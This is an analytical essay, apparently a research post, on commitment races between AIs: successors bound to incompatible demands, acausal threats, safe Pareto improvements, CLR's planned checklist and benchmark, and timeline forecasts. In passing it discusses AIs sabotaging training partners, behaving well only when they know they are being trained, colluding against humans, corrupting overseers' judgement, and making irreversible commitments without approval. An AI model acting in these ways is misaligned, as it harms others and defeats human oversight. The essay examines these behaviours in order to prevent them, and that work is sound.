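Governments can reverse most of their promises if they accept the consequences. They can repeal laws, withdraw from treaties and back down from ultimatums, though a leader who backs down looks weak. A superintelligence could help greatly here, for instance by designing inspections that let two governments drop their ultimatums together.

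Commitments built into machinery are harder to undo. A government that installs automatic retaliation has a reason to make it impossible to switch off, because an enemy would otherwise put pressure on whoever holds the switch. A superintelligence could search for a flaw in the system, but the builders will have tried to leave none, and tampering might trigger the retaliation. Even if the superintelligence found a safe way in, the government might refuse to let it try, for fear that the enemy would notice.

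Governments can also commit themselves to waiting. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for an industry-wide pause in frontier AI development, followed by an international agreement. (They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads.) Two promises to pause are compatible, unlike two demands for 60 per cent of the same resource, so both governments can make them at once without disaster. But each has to verify that the other is keeping its promise, which is difficult.

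### AIs that bind their successors

An early AI could bind itself by deploying another agent with fixed instructions that outsiders can audit. This may be the most dangerous kind of early commitment, because the audit makes it credible and the fixed instructions make it hard to reverse.

CLR's example of two AIs that each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of a resource depends on a delay in verification. Suppose there are 100 units and verification takes five days. A locks in its demand on Monday. B can't yet verify this on Wednesday, and locks in its own demand. B confirms A's commitment on Saturday, and A confirms B's the following Monday. Both successors insist on 60 units, so neither gets any.

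If verification had been instant, B would have seen A's commitment on Monday and settled for 40, which is better than nothing. The delay turned an unequal deal into a conflict. B could have checked before committing, but A might have committed in the meantime.

Each AI can estimate this risk. Suppose A thinks there is a 1 per cent chance on any given day that B will lock in its demand. The demands clash if B locks in up to five days before A, because A can't yet see B's demand, or up to five days after, because B can't yet see A's. The window of risk is therefore ten days, twice the delay.

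| Time needed to verify | Chance of a clash, as A sees it | Value to A of locking in 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | under 0.1% | about 60 |
| 1 day | 2% | 58.8 |
| 5 days | 10% | 54.3 |
| 30 days | 45% | 32.8 |

Waiting is worth 40 units to A if B locks in first and 50 if neither does and they split the resource evenly. A does better to lock in if the delay is five days, but to wait if it is 30 days. A long delay can therefore discourage commitment if the AIs take it into account.

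The weak point in A's reasoning is the 1 per cent chance it assigns to a clash. Two AIs built with similar technology may acquire the ability to bind successors in the same week. If they do, both will make this calculation within days of each other and conclude that locking in is worth about 54 units, which makes a clash nearly certain. Faster verification would help, but the result would still be unfair, because the AI that locked in an hour earlier would get 60 units.

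A superintelligence might come too late to help either side. It may itself be one of the successors, able to explain why insisting on 60 is foolish but still insisting on it. If it is a separate system and can undo its own side's commitment, it can accept 40 and prevent the conflict. But if the other side also has a superintelligence that can do this, the two are playing Chicken again, because each would prefer the other to give way first.

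### Commitments on the other side

An aligned superintelligence can release agents from their commitments only if it or its overseers control them, so it cannot release a foreign government's AI, a misaligned AI or a distant civilisation. In acausal dealings, who counts as "first" depends on what agents know rather than on dates, so some distant agents may have bound themselves long before humans existed. The fifth assumption, taken literally, could already be false.

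Such a commitment doesn't have to be a catastrophe, because conflict requires our side to refuse as well. If a rival has irrevocably demanded 60 out of 100 and our side is still free, our superintelligence can take the remaining 40. If the rival has demanded 90, it can take 10. These are bad deals, but they avoid conflict, so it matters most that we aren't already bound when the superintelligence arrives. It would still have to decide how often to refuse, because always accepting what is left would encourage rivals to leave very little.

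### Whether there is any hurry

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that agents don't have to commit quickly. The post names only two deadlines. One comes when you read and verify other parties' commitments by simulating them. Until then their threats can't affect you, so you can think for as long as you like. The other comes if you have used so much computing power to reach a decision that nobody else could reproduce it, even with a computer the size of a galaxy. Others then can't read your commitment, so it can't deter them.

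Neither deadline depends on how much time has passed. A civilisation that avoids simulating dangerous strangers could spend a thousand years on philosophy and then commit, as long as its reasoning was still simple enough for others to follow. This would fit well with deferral, in which humans would first build an aligned superintelligence, then let it choose our commitments, and only then look at anyone else's.

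The argument works best for parties who never meet. The two AIs in CLR's example share a planet, so even if they refused to read each other's commitments, their successors would still meet when each came to collect 60 units. A rival on Earth can also seize a resource, steal a model or attack while we are thinking, so races on Earth have other deadlines besides the two in the post.

The difficulty with distant parties is that an agent may accidentally imagine them too accurately. This soon made the post's author less certain. A good guess about what they would accept is already a rough simulation of them. The problem may get worse with intelligence. A chess master can't look at a position without seeing the threats in it, and a superintelligence may find it equally hard to think about a type of mind without seeing what such a mind would do.

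The author suggested that an agent might protect itself by committing beforehand to ignore anything it imagines by accident. This commitment is simple enough to make early, but an agent may not be wise enough to think of it in time. It would also be made in ignorance. The agent would have to define "by accident", and it might have to ignore a generous offer it had glimpsed, just as it would ignore a threat. The author still expected that agents could avoid accidental imagining, but was "no longer very certain".

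### Human thought about distant agents

People already write about distant superintelligences and what they might threaten. If imagining these agents accurately exposes us to their threats, this speculation might weaken our position before an aligned superintelligence can protect us.

The main argument against worrying is that humans imagine future AIs too crudely to give them a reason to make threats. An agent benefits from making a threat only if its victims behave differently because of it. Suppose someone imagines an AI that wants paperclips and will torture anyone who doesn't make them. She would imagine it the same way whether or not a real AI had committed itself to the threat, so a real AI gains nothing from her by making the commitment. It could gain something only if she could imagine AIs accurately enough to distinguish those that would carry out the threat from those that wouldn't,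 and no human can do that for a mind that nobody has seen.

Humans also have little to offer a distant agent. If it wants our resources, it would presumably care about the policy of whoever eventually controls those resources, possibly a superintelligence. If that superintelligence is free to disregard what people in 2026 feared, those fears shouldn't matter much to the distant agent.

On the other hand, the post's author suggests that a simple mind might be able to imagine the algorithms a complex one uses to make decisions. If so, humans might understand one important part of a superintelligence, such as how it sets its demands, without understanding the rest. An accurate picture of that part might be enough for its threats to influence us.

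Developers train AIs on what people write, so a superintelligence may start out knowing a lot of human speculation about hostile minds, without ever having had the chance to avoid it. People might also make binding commitments out of fear. A group that came to believe in a particular threat could build an AI to appease the threatener, or one committed to defying it.

The arguments against worrying seem stronger for human thought as it is now. They get weaker as AIs become able to model other minds in detail, because AIs might acquire the accuracy that humans lack. Studying bargaining in general is also different from trying to work out what one particular agent has committed to. The work on fair demands and SPIs is almost entirely general, and it would be a pity to give it up for fear of the more targeted kind.

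### One system or several

If a single aligned superintelligence dominates the world, most races on Earth end, because it has no equal to bargain with and can probably dismantle dangerous machinery that humans left behind. It could then be in a race only with distant agents, and for them the no-hurry argument has at least some force. The fifth assumption is therefore much easier to believe if there is only one such system.

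The number of pairs of systems that could lock in incompatible demands grows faster than the number of systems. Two systems form one pair, five form 10 and nine form 36. If each pair has an independent 1 per cent chance of locking in incompatible demands, the chance that at least one pair does so is about 10 per cent with five systems and 30 per cent with nine.

The chances may not be independent, and more parties can also make the world safer. A state that attacks another has to consider how everyone else will respond, and nine states have had nuclear weapons without a nuclear war between them. Every party would also have superhuman advice. If a commitment would obviously lead to disaster, an AI that follows instructions properly should say so before carrying it out. Such a warning wouldn't help in CLR's example, because neither AI could foresee the clash.

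It is unclear how one system would become dominant enough to end commitment races. Its owners might have to sabotage every competing project, and a government that saw this coming could threaten war to prevent it, which might itself start a commitment race. If one system did dominate, the world would depend on its attitudes to risk and evidence, with no rival to expose a mistake in them.

Theft could quickly turn one system into several. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trains an AI that can automate AI research, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who is on OpenAI's board but speaking for himself, says companies should pause further work on algorithms until they can protect their models and secrets. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence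 while it was still improving itself, and American companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong.

A stolen copy would at least reason about bargaining much as the original does, and shared decision procedures are most likely to prevent conflict between AIs that reason alike. But different people would control the two, and the thieves might retrain their copy.

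### How long the interval may be

Early AIs are most likely to bind their successors after AIs take over AI research, and so design those successors, but before a superintelligence arrives that understands bargaining well enough to be trusted with it. As of late 2026, forecasters disagree about both dates.

Much of the recent debate started with METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. In November, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR estimated that AI progress there was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders mostly can't judge how convincing it is.

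Lifland and colleagues now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AIs better than top human experts at virtually everything will also arrive before 2028. If both arrive in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

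Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He thinks this will compress so much progress into one year that AIs will match the best experts in every field soon afterwards, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but agrees that superintelligence would quickly follow.

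Forecasts from earlier in the year predicted slower progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared real progress with a scenario their group had published, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Real progress was at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, this transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

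Sceptics doubt that the second step follows easily from the first. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research and gives no evidence about what comes after. AIs might become superb at AI research and still need data from other fields that they can't collect quickly. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* questions the first date as well. It cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which suggest that the tasks AIs can handle in real work are far shorter than the forecasts assume.

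ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, shows how much depends on a single assumption. The model there is based on the AI Futures Project's but treats one research skill differently. This is the ability to tell whether an improvement on a measured score is a real improvement, which is hard to train because nobody can easily check the answer. If this skill improves as quickly as the more checkable ones, AIs surpass top experts at virtually everything in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that speed, they do so in February 2029, 20 months later.

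Understanding of bargaining is hard to check in the same way. If the interval is long because such skills lag, the AIs that run AI research during it may be excellent engineers with poor judgement about commitments, and they could make commitments for a year or two.

A short interval leaves less time for such mistakes, but people and AIs may have to make more decisions each month. If the chance of an irreversible mistake is 1 per cent a month, the total chance is 6 per cent over six months and 21 per cent over two years. If the same number of binding decisions has to be made in six months as in two years, the monthly chance might be 4 per cent, and the total about 22 per cent. A short interval also gives overseers less time to study what they are approving. The AIs will also have other urgent work. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach to alignment has better than even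 odds of letting us control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will solve that problem during the same interval.

The length of the interval also affects how many rivals there will be. If the leading developer is six months ahead and the interval lasts six months, the leader has a superintelligence by the time the next developer automates AI research. If the interval lasts two years, both developers spend 18 months with AIs that can bind their successors but are not yet superintelligent. If someone steals the leader's model on the first day, the leader and the thief both have such AIs for the entire interval.

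## What can be left for later and what cannot

Suppose, for illustration, that the five assumptions behind the case for deferral are independent. The chance that all five hold is 59 per cent if each is 90 per cent likely, and 77 per cent if each is 95 per cent likely. Deferral would then probably work, but it would still be sensible to prepare in case it didn't.

The assumptions are not independent, because the same circumstances affect several of them. If bargaining theory is easy, a solution probably exists, an AI will probably find it early, and overseers will probably understand it. If the subject is hard, all three are less likely. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, and each assumption has a 99 per cent chance of holding in the easy case and an 81 per cent chance in the hard one. Each still has a 90 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is 65 per cent, compared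 with 59 per cent if they were independent. Other circumstances make one assumption more likely and another less likely. For example, a developer that hurries towards superintelligence gives weaker AIs less time to bind anyone, but it also has less time to work on alignment.

A failed assumption might not lead to disaster, for example if rivals make modest demands. Nobody knows how often it would, but if one failure in ten ended in disaster, the chance of disaster would be about 4 per cent if each assumption were 90 per cent likely to hold, and about 2 per cent if each were 95 per cent likely. A risk of this size would justify some human work, unless a superintelligence could do the same work better later.

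### Would a delay remove an option?

To decide whether a task can be left to a superintelligence, we can ask whether waiting would take away anyone's options. Proving a theorem about bargaining can wait, because the theorem will still be true later and an AI may prove it in an afternoon. But a company that builds an AI permanently barred from changing its values may never get a chance to reconsider.

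By this test, complete theories of bargaining and decision theory can wait, and the critics of deferral mostly agree. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, DiGiovanni said humans should "mostly punt" the choice of bargaining strategy to smarter AIs, but make sure something like safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) is in place before it is too late. In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni similarly recommended studying how to use aligned AI assistants to reduce conflict, and giving low priority to questions those assistants could probably answer themselves. In his 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni plans to leave to AIs the question of which attitudes to decision theory would make an agent willing to use SPIs.

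Some theoretical questions are more urgent because a near-term decision depends on them. For example, it may be harder to persuade others to accept an SPI once one side has made its commitments. If so, a developer that puts off the decision could lose the option when a rival commits first. DiGiovanni wants to work this out now because the answer affects when developers would have to act.

### Tasks that cannot wait

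Preventing bad commitments is the clearest example. In his reply to the reader who favoured deferral, DiGiovanni said he wanted to know which decisions about early AIs' commitments are probably bad, so that he could advise against them. His example was training an AI to follow a fair bargaining policy and taking no other precautions. This could lead to the kind of war that Kokotajlo described between two AIs with different ideas of bullying, though the plan would sound responsible to most developers. An adviser could object to it without having a better theory of fairness, because she would only need to know that a rival might define fairness differently.

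DiGiovanni also wants to know how often AIs would end up in conflict just by rationally following their incentives. Developers need the answer before they let even an aligned AI make binding agreements, because how cautious they should be depends on it.

Work on cooperative commitments may need to start early because other parties have to believe them. An aligned AI can sincerely promise not to raise its demands if its rival agrees to a less destructive form of conflict, but the promise achieves nothing if the rival can't check it. If checking it required a trustworthy record of the AI's training, a superintelligence in 2030 couldn't recover records that nobody kept in 2027, even if it could design an excellent record-keeping system. DiGiovanni puts credibility among his less important reasons for working now and is unsure how much it matters, but he points out that making commitments credible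 is a separate task from alignment.

The parties might also need to agree on a procedure in advance, such as a ten-day waiting period before any commitment becomes binding. At the end of the period, each party would confirm or withdraw its commitment, and could take the others' decisions into account. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 per cent of a resource. If verification again takes five days, the waiting period would let each AI learn of the other's demand while it could still withdraw its own. This wouldn't end the race, because each AI might try to be the first to announce that it will confirm its demand whatever happens. The waiting period could still prevent clashes that neither side saw coming, but only if both had accepted it before making their demands.

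The first AIs that people trust will influence their successors, so a poor attitude to threats could persist even if nobody made it permanent on purpose. One commenter told Kokotajlo that AIs that learn from humans about threats, or defer to humans about them, will handle them roughly as well as humans do. The commenter thought this was a low standard, since people give in to empty threats and governments often negotiate with terrorists.

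Kokotajlo expects AIs to be much better at this than humans by default. He also thinks human society copes fairly well. For example, most people would probably pay a ransom for a loved one, but kidnapping is rare because governments suppress it. But he agreed with the commenter about AIs that merely defer to humans. If AI does lead to a really nasty conflict on Earth, he thinks there is a good chance, possibly above 50%, that it will happen this way. The commenter added that exploitation could become much worse. Human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content if they want their labour, whereas a superintelligence could demand that its victims build an AI to serve it and then let that AI take over.

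Future overseers might be able to give these questions to many digital copies of humans, which could think for much longer than any committee, but someone would still have to decide whom to copy. DiGiovanni warns that this choice could depend on accidents of history, and that competition may already have distorted the philosophical views of the people closest to advanced AI.

### If alignment fails

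Supporters of deferral can argue that work on bargaining is wasted if alignment fails, since no AI will then use it on our behalf. DiGiovanni replies that developers may be able to shape an AI's goals and priors somewhat without fully aligning it, which could make dangerous commitments less attractive to the AI. This might prevent outcomes even worse than human extinction, such as a war in which AIs torture simulated people to pressure each other.

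The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 series on artificial general intelligence, identifies two especially promising directions for technical research. One is to prevent aligned AIs from locking in catastrophic bargaining decisions. The other is to study how AIs develop a preference for conflict, because developers might be able to prevent this even in otherwise misaligned AIs.

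Competitive training is one possible source of a desire to harm others. Suppose developers train two AIs together and keep whichever scores higher. In each round, an AI can work, which earns it 5 points, or sabotage the other, which earns it 4 and takes 4 from the other. An AI that cares only about its own score will work. But sabotage improves its score relative to the other's by 3 points more than working does, so the training favours AIs that sabotage. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni argue that such training can make AIs want to harm others, whatever their other goals. Developers could remove this pressure by scoring each AI separately, without having to predict those other goals.

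This might not be enough, because the training has to affect the AI's goals before the AI learns to behave well just because it knows it is in training. An AI that learned to harm its training partner might never do the same to strangers, in which case the danger was already small. But developers can't leave the choice of training method to the superintelligence that the training will produce.

### Instructions for early AIs

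DiGiovanni thinks we may need to align an AI's decision theory with our goals, because AIs might not converge on a correct one before they face high-stakes decisions. Since humans disagree so much about decision theory, he suggests a minimal version, in which developers instruct aligned AIs to be cautious about hard decision-theoretic problems that the AIs think they have to settle without consulting humans. He admits that this may sound obvious, but developers might still fail to do it. He mentions the "law of earlier failure", roughly the idea that things tend to go wrong sooner and in simpler ways than people expect.

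It can be hard to say what caution requires. Suppose an AI has lost contact with its overseers and receives an ultimatum to hand over 90 of 100 units within an hour or face war. It can't postpone the decision, because the other side will treat silence as a refusal. Giving way may encourage more ultimatums, but refusing may start a war that leaves no overseers to consult. The overseers might have instructed the AI to choose the reply that leaves them the most freedom later, and never to commit to a response to future ultimatums. It would then probably hand over the 90 units. But a rival that knew about these instructions could cut the connection on purpose and then send the ultimatum. The overseers would have to decide beforehand how much of this exploitation to accept, which is why DiGiovanni adds that they need to understand the subject too.

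In 2022, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni proposed a fuller set of instructions, a manual for overseers. It would explain how to train aligned AIs to avoid the cooperation failures the three describe, and how to keep an AI from corrupting its overseers' thinking about bargaining. For example, overseers could be instructed to write down how bad they think a war would be before they hear the AI's recommendation.

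The 2022 proposals also include telling AIs not to reason about distant superintelligences at all. This instruction can't wait, because an AI that has learned of a distant threat may not be able to undo the effect on its bargaining position. Supporters of deferral have reason to agree, since the original argument of *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* depends on agents not simulating each other before they commit. That argument would not help a superintelligence that had already simulated other agents.

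A temporary ban would give up some possible gains from acausal trade, but overseers could lift it once they knew more. Deciding how much to ban would be harder. An AI can hardly plan for an unknown rival on Earth without imagining how strangers bargain, and some of its conclusions may apply to distant agents too. A ban on the entire subject would be easier to enforce, but it might stop the AI from warning its overseers that they were about to run a dangerous simulation.

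### The checklist and the benchmark

CLR is working on a narrower version of these ideas that focuses on keeping SPIs available. It plans to collect scenarios in which an early decision rules them out, such as when the rule against changing values outlives the people who could approve an exception. It hopes to turn these scenarios into a checklist of simple risk factors that AIs and humans could consult before making such decisions.

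DiGiovanni says he might drop the checklist if most of the risk turns out to come from general commitment races, which a checklist can't do much about. He might also drop it if people and AIs would avoid the mistakes anyway once they had heard of SPIs. The scenarios would still be useful for designing tests of models, and they might persuade companies to put good material about SPIs in their training data. CLR plans to write a case for preserving SPIs, aimed at the technical staff who make decisions about training and deployment. For now, it will ask companies only for measures that take little effort.

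CLR's second project is a benchmark, or standard set of tasks, for measuring how well AIs can do research on SPIs. It should help researchers decide which tasks an AI can do alone. Where an AI can only help, the benchmark should show them how to split up the task and when the AI should check in with a human. The planned tasks include:

- finding places where a complicated document confuses different meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs"
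- telling important objections from ones that are only superficially plausible
- reproducing unpublished results, including finding and repairing mistakes in theoretical claims
- turning informal ideas into mathematical models and proving results about them
- helping to evaluate work by other models or by human researchers

A good benchmark would make it easier to judge what can wait. Suppose a question would take a researcher three months, and the benchmark suggests that AIs will be able to answer it reliably six months from now. The researcher should probably leave it to them, unless a company has to act on the answer sooner. A model that is good at proofs but bad at spotting confusion might still need a human to check whether it has proved the right thing.

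CLR plans to use the benchmark internally and not offer it to companies as a training target, because better conceptual reasoning in general could also help people or AIs do harm. It also plans to collect arguments that look convincing but contain subtle mistakes. These arguments could later help AIs learn the subject.

There are few results so far. By the summer of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had posted a brief report on its first tests of models but was still building the benchmark. According to CLR's *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals*, only about 2.5 full-time-equivalent people work on SPIs. CLR scheduled a four-week online course for August, partly to find more people to do this work.

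### Objections to working on this now

Some alignment researchers consider this work too remote from anything likely to matter. One reader of the agenda asked why powerful AIs wouldn't work out SPIs for themselves. The reader also argued that, because so few people work on conceptual problems in alignment, they should choose something with a more recognisable impact. DiGiovanni agreed that AIs will probably use SPIs by default, but replied that this isn't certain enough when the stakes are so high. He didn't expect that argument alone to convince people who don't already share CLR's priorities.

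A supporter and a critic may therefore differ mainly about the numbers. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic war between AIs that SPIs could prevent, and a 90 per cent chance that the AIs will use SPIs without further human work. The remaining risk is 0.2 per cent. If CLR's work halves it, the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points, which is a lot for a handful of researchers. If the chance of such a war is a hundred times smaller, or the work has almost no effect, the researchers should probably do something else. Another commenter, who had also worked on SPIs, asked for a list of concrete scenarios in which SPIs should help. Such a list would make these numbers easier to estimate.

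The reader also doubted that tests on present models would reveal anything about the powerful AIs that CLR is worried about. DiGiovanni replied that AI safety researchers often study current models to prepare for more dangerous ones, and that he saw no particular reason why this would fail here. The agenda is more cautious, calling it unclear how well the evidence will carry over. Present models may make mistakes about SPIs because their training data contains little about them, and such mistakes could soon disappear. A tendency to agree to any commitment a user asks for might last longer. DiGiovanni expects practice with these tests to be useful in the long run, but if the results are uninformative, he will concentrate on the conceptual work and on preparing for AI research assistants.

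Training AIs to avoid hasty commitments could also backfire by delaying useful ones. Suppose an AI has learned to wait a month before it makes any commitment. A rival offers to replace real wars with simulated ones, but only if the AI accepts within a week. The AI lets the offer lapse, and the two remain in danger of a real war. This risk is one reason DiGiovanni looks for narrow, obvious mistakes instead of trying to change how AIs bargain in general. Making AIs better at cooperating may also make them better at colluding against humans, a risk that the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions but doesn't analyse.

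Research can do harm if it reveals something that weakens a bargainer's position. DiGiovanni warns that learning more about the details of acausal trade might be unwise for us, because agents may have strategic reasons not to let certain evidence influence their decisions. This concern applies much less to research on how to keep options open, because a developer can learn not to give an AI an unchangeable rule without learning what any distant agent wants.

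### What survives the objections

If AIs would work out SPIs on their own, CLR's checklist and benchmark would add little. The instruction to be cautious would still be worth giving, since it takes almost no effort to write and overseers could change it later. If the results of tests on current models don't carry over to future ones, CLR can drop the tests and keep its advice about commitments, which doesn't depend on how current models behave.

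The risk of delaying useful commitments is harder to deal with, because it is a reason not to instruct an AI to be cautious. Overseers could make an exception for commitments that only reduce the damage from conflict, but the AI would have to recognise them correctly, and a rival might disguise a harmful commitment as one of them. It might be better to forbid the AI only from binding itself permanently to a demand or a threat without approval, and leave it free to accept less destructive ways of settling a conflict.

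If learning about other agents is dangerous, the case for a temporary ban on reasoning about distant superintelligences is stronger, and humans should also leave the details of acausal trade alone. None of these objections seems to apply to keeping trustworthy records of how developers train their AIs. Such records contain no information about distant agents and don't delay any commitment, and governments could also use them to verify a pause in AI development.
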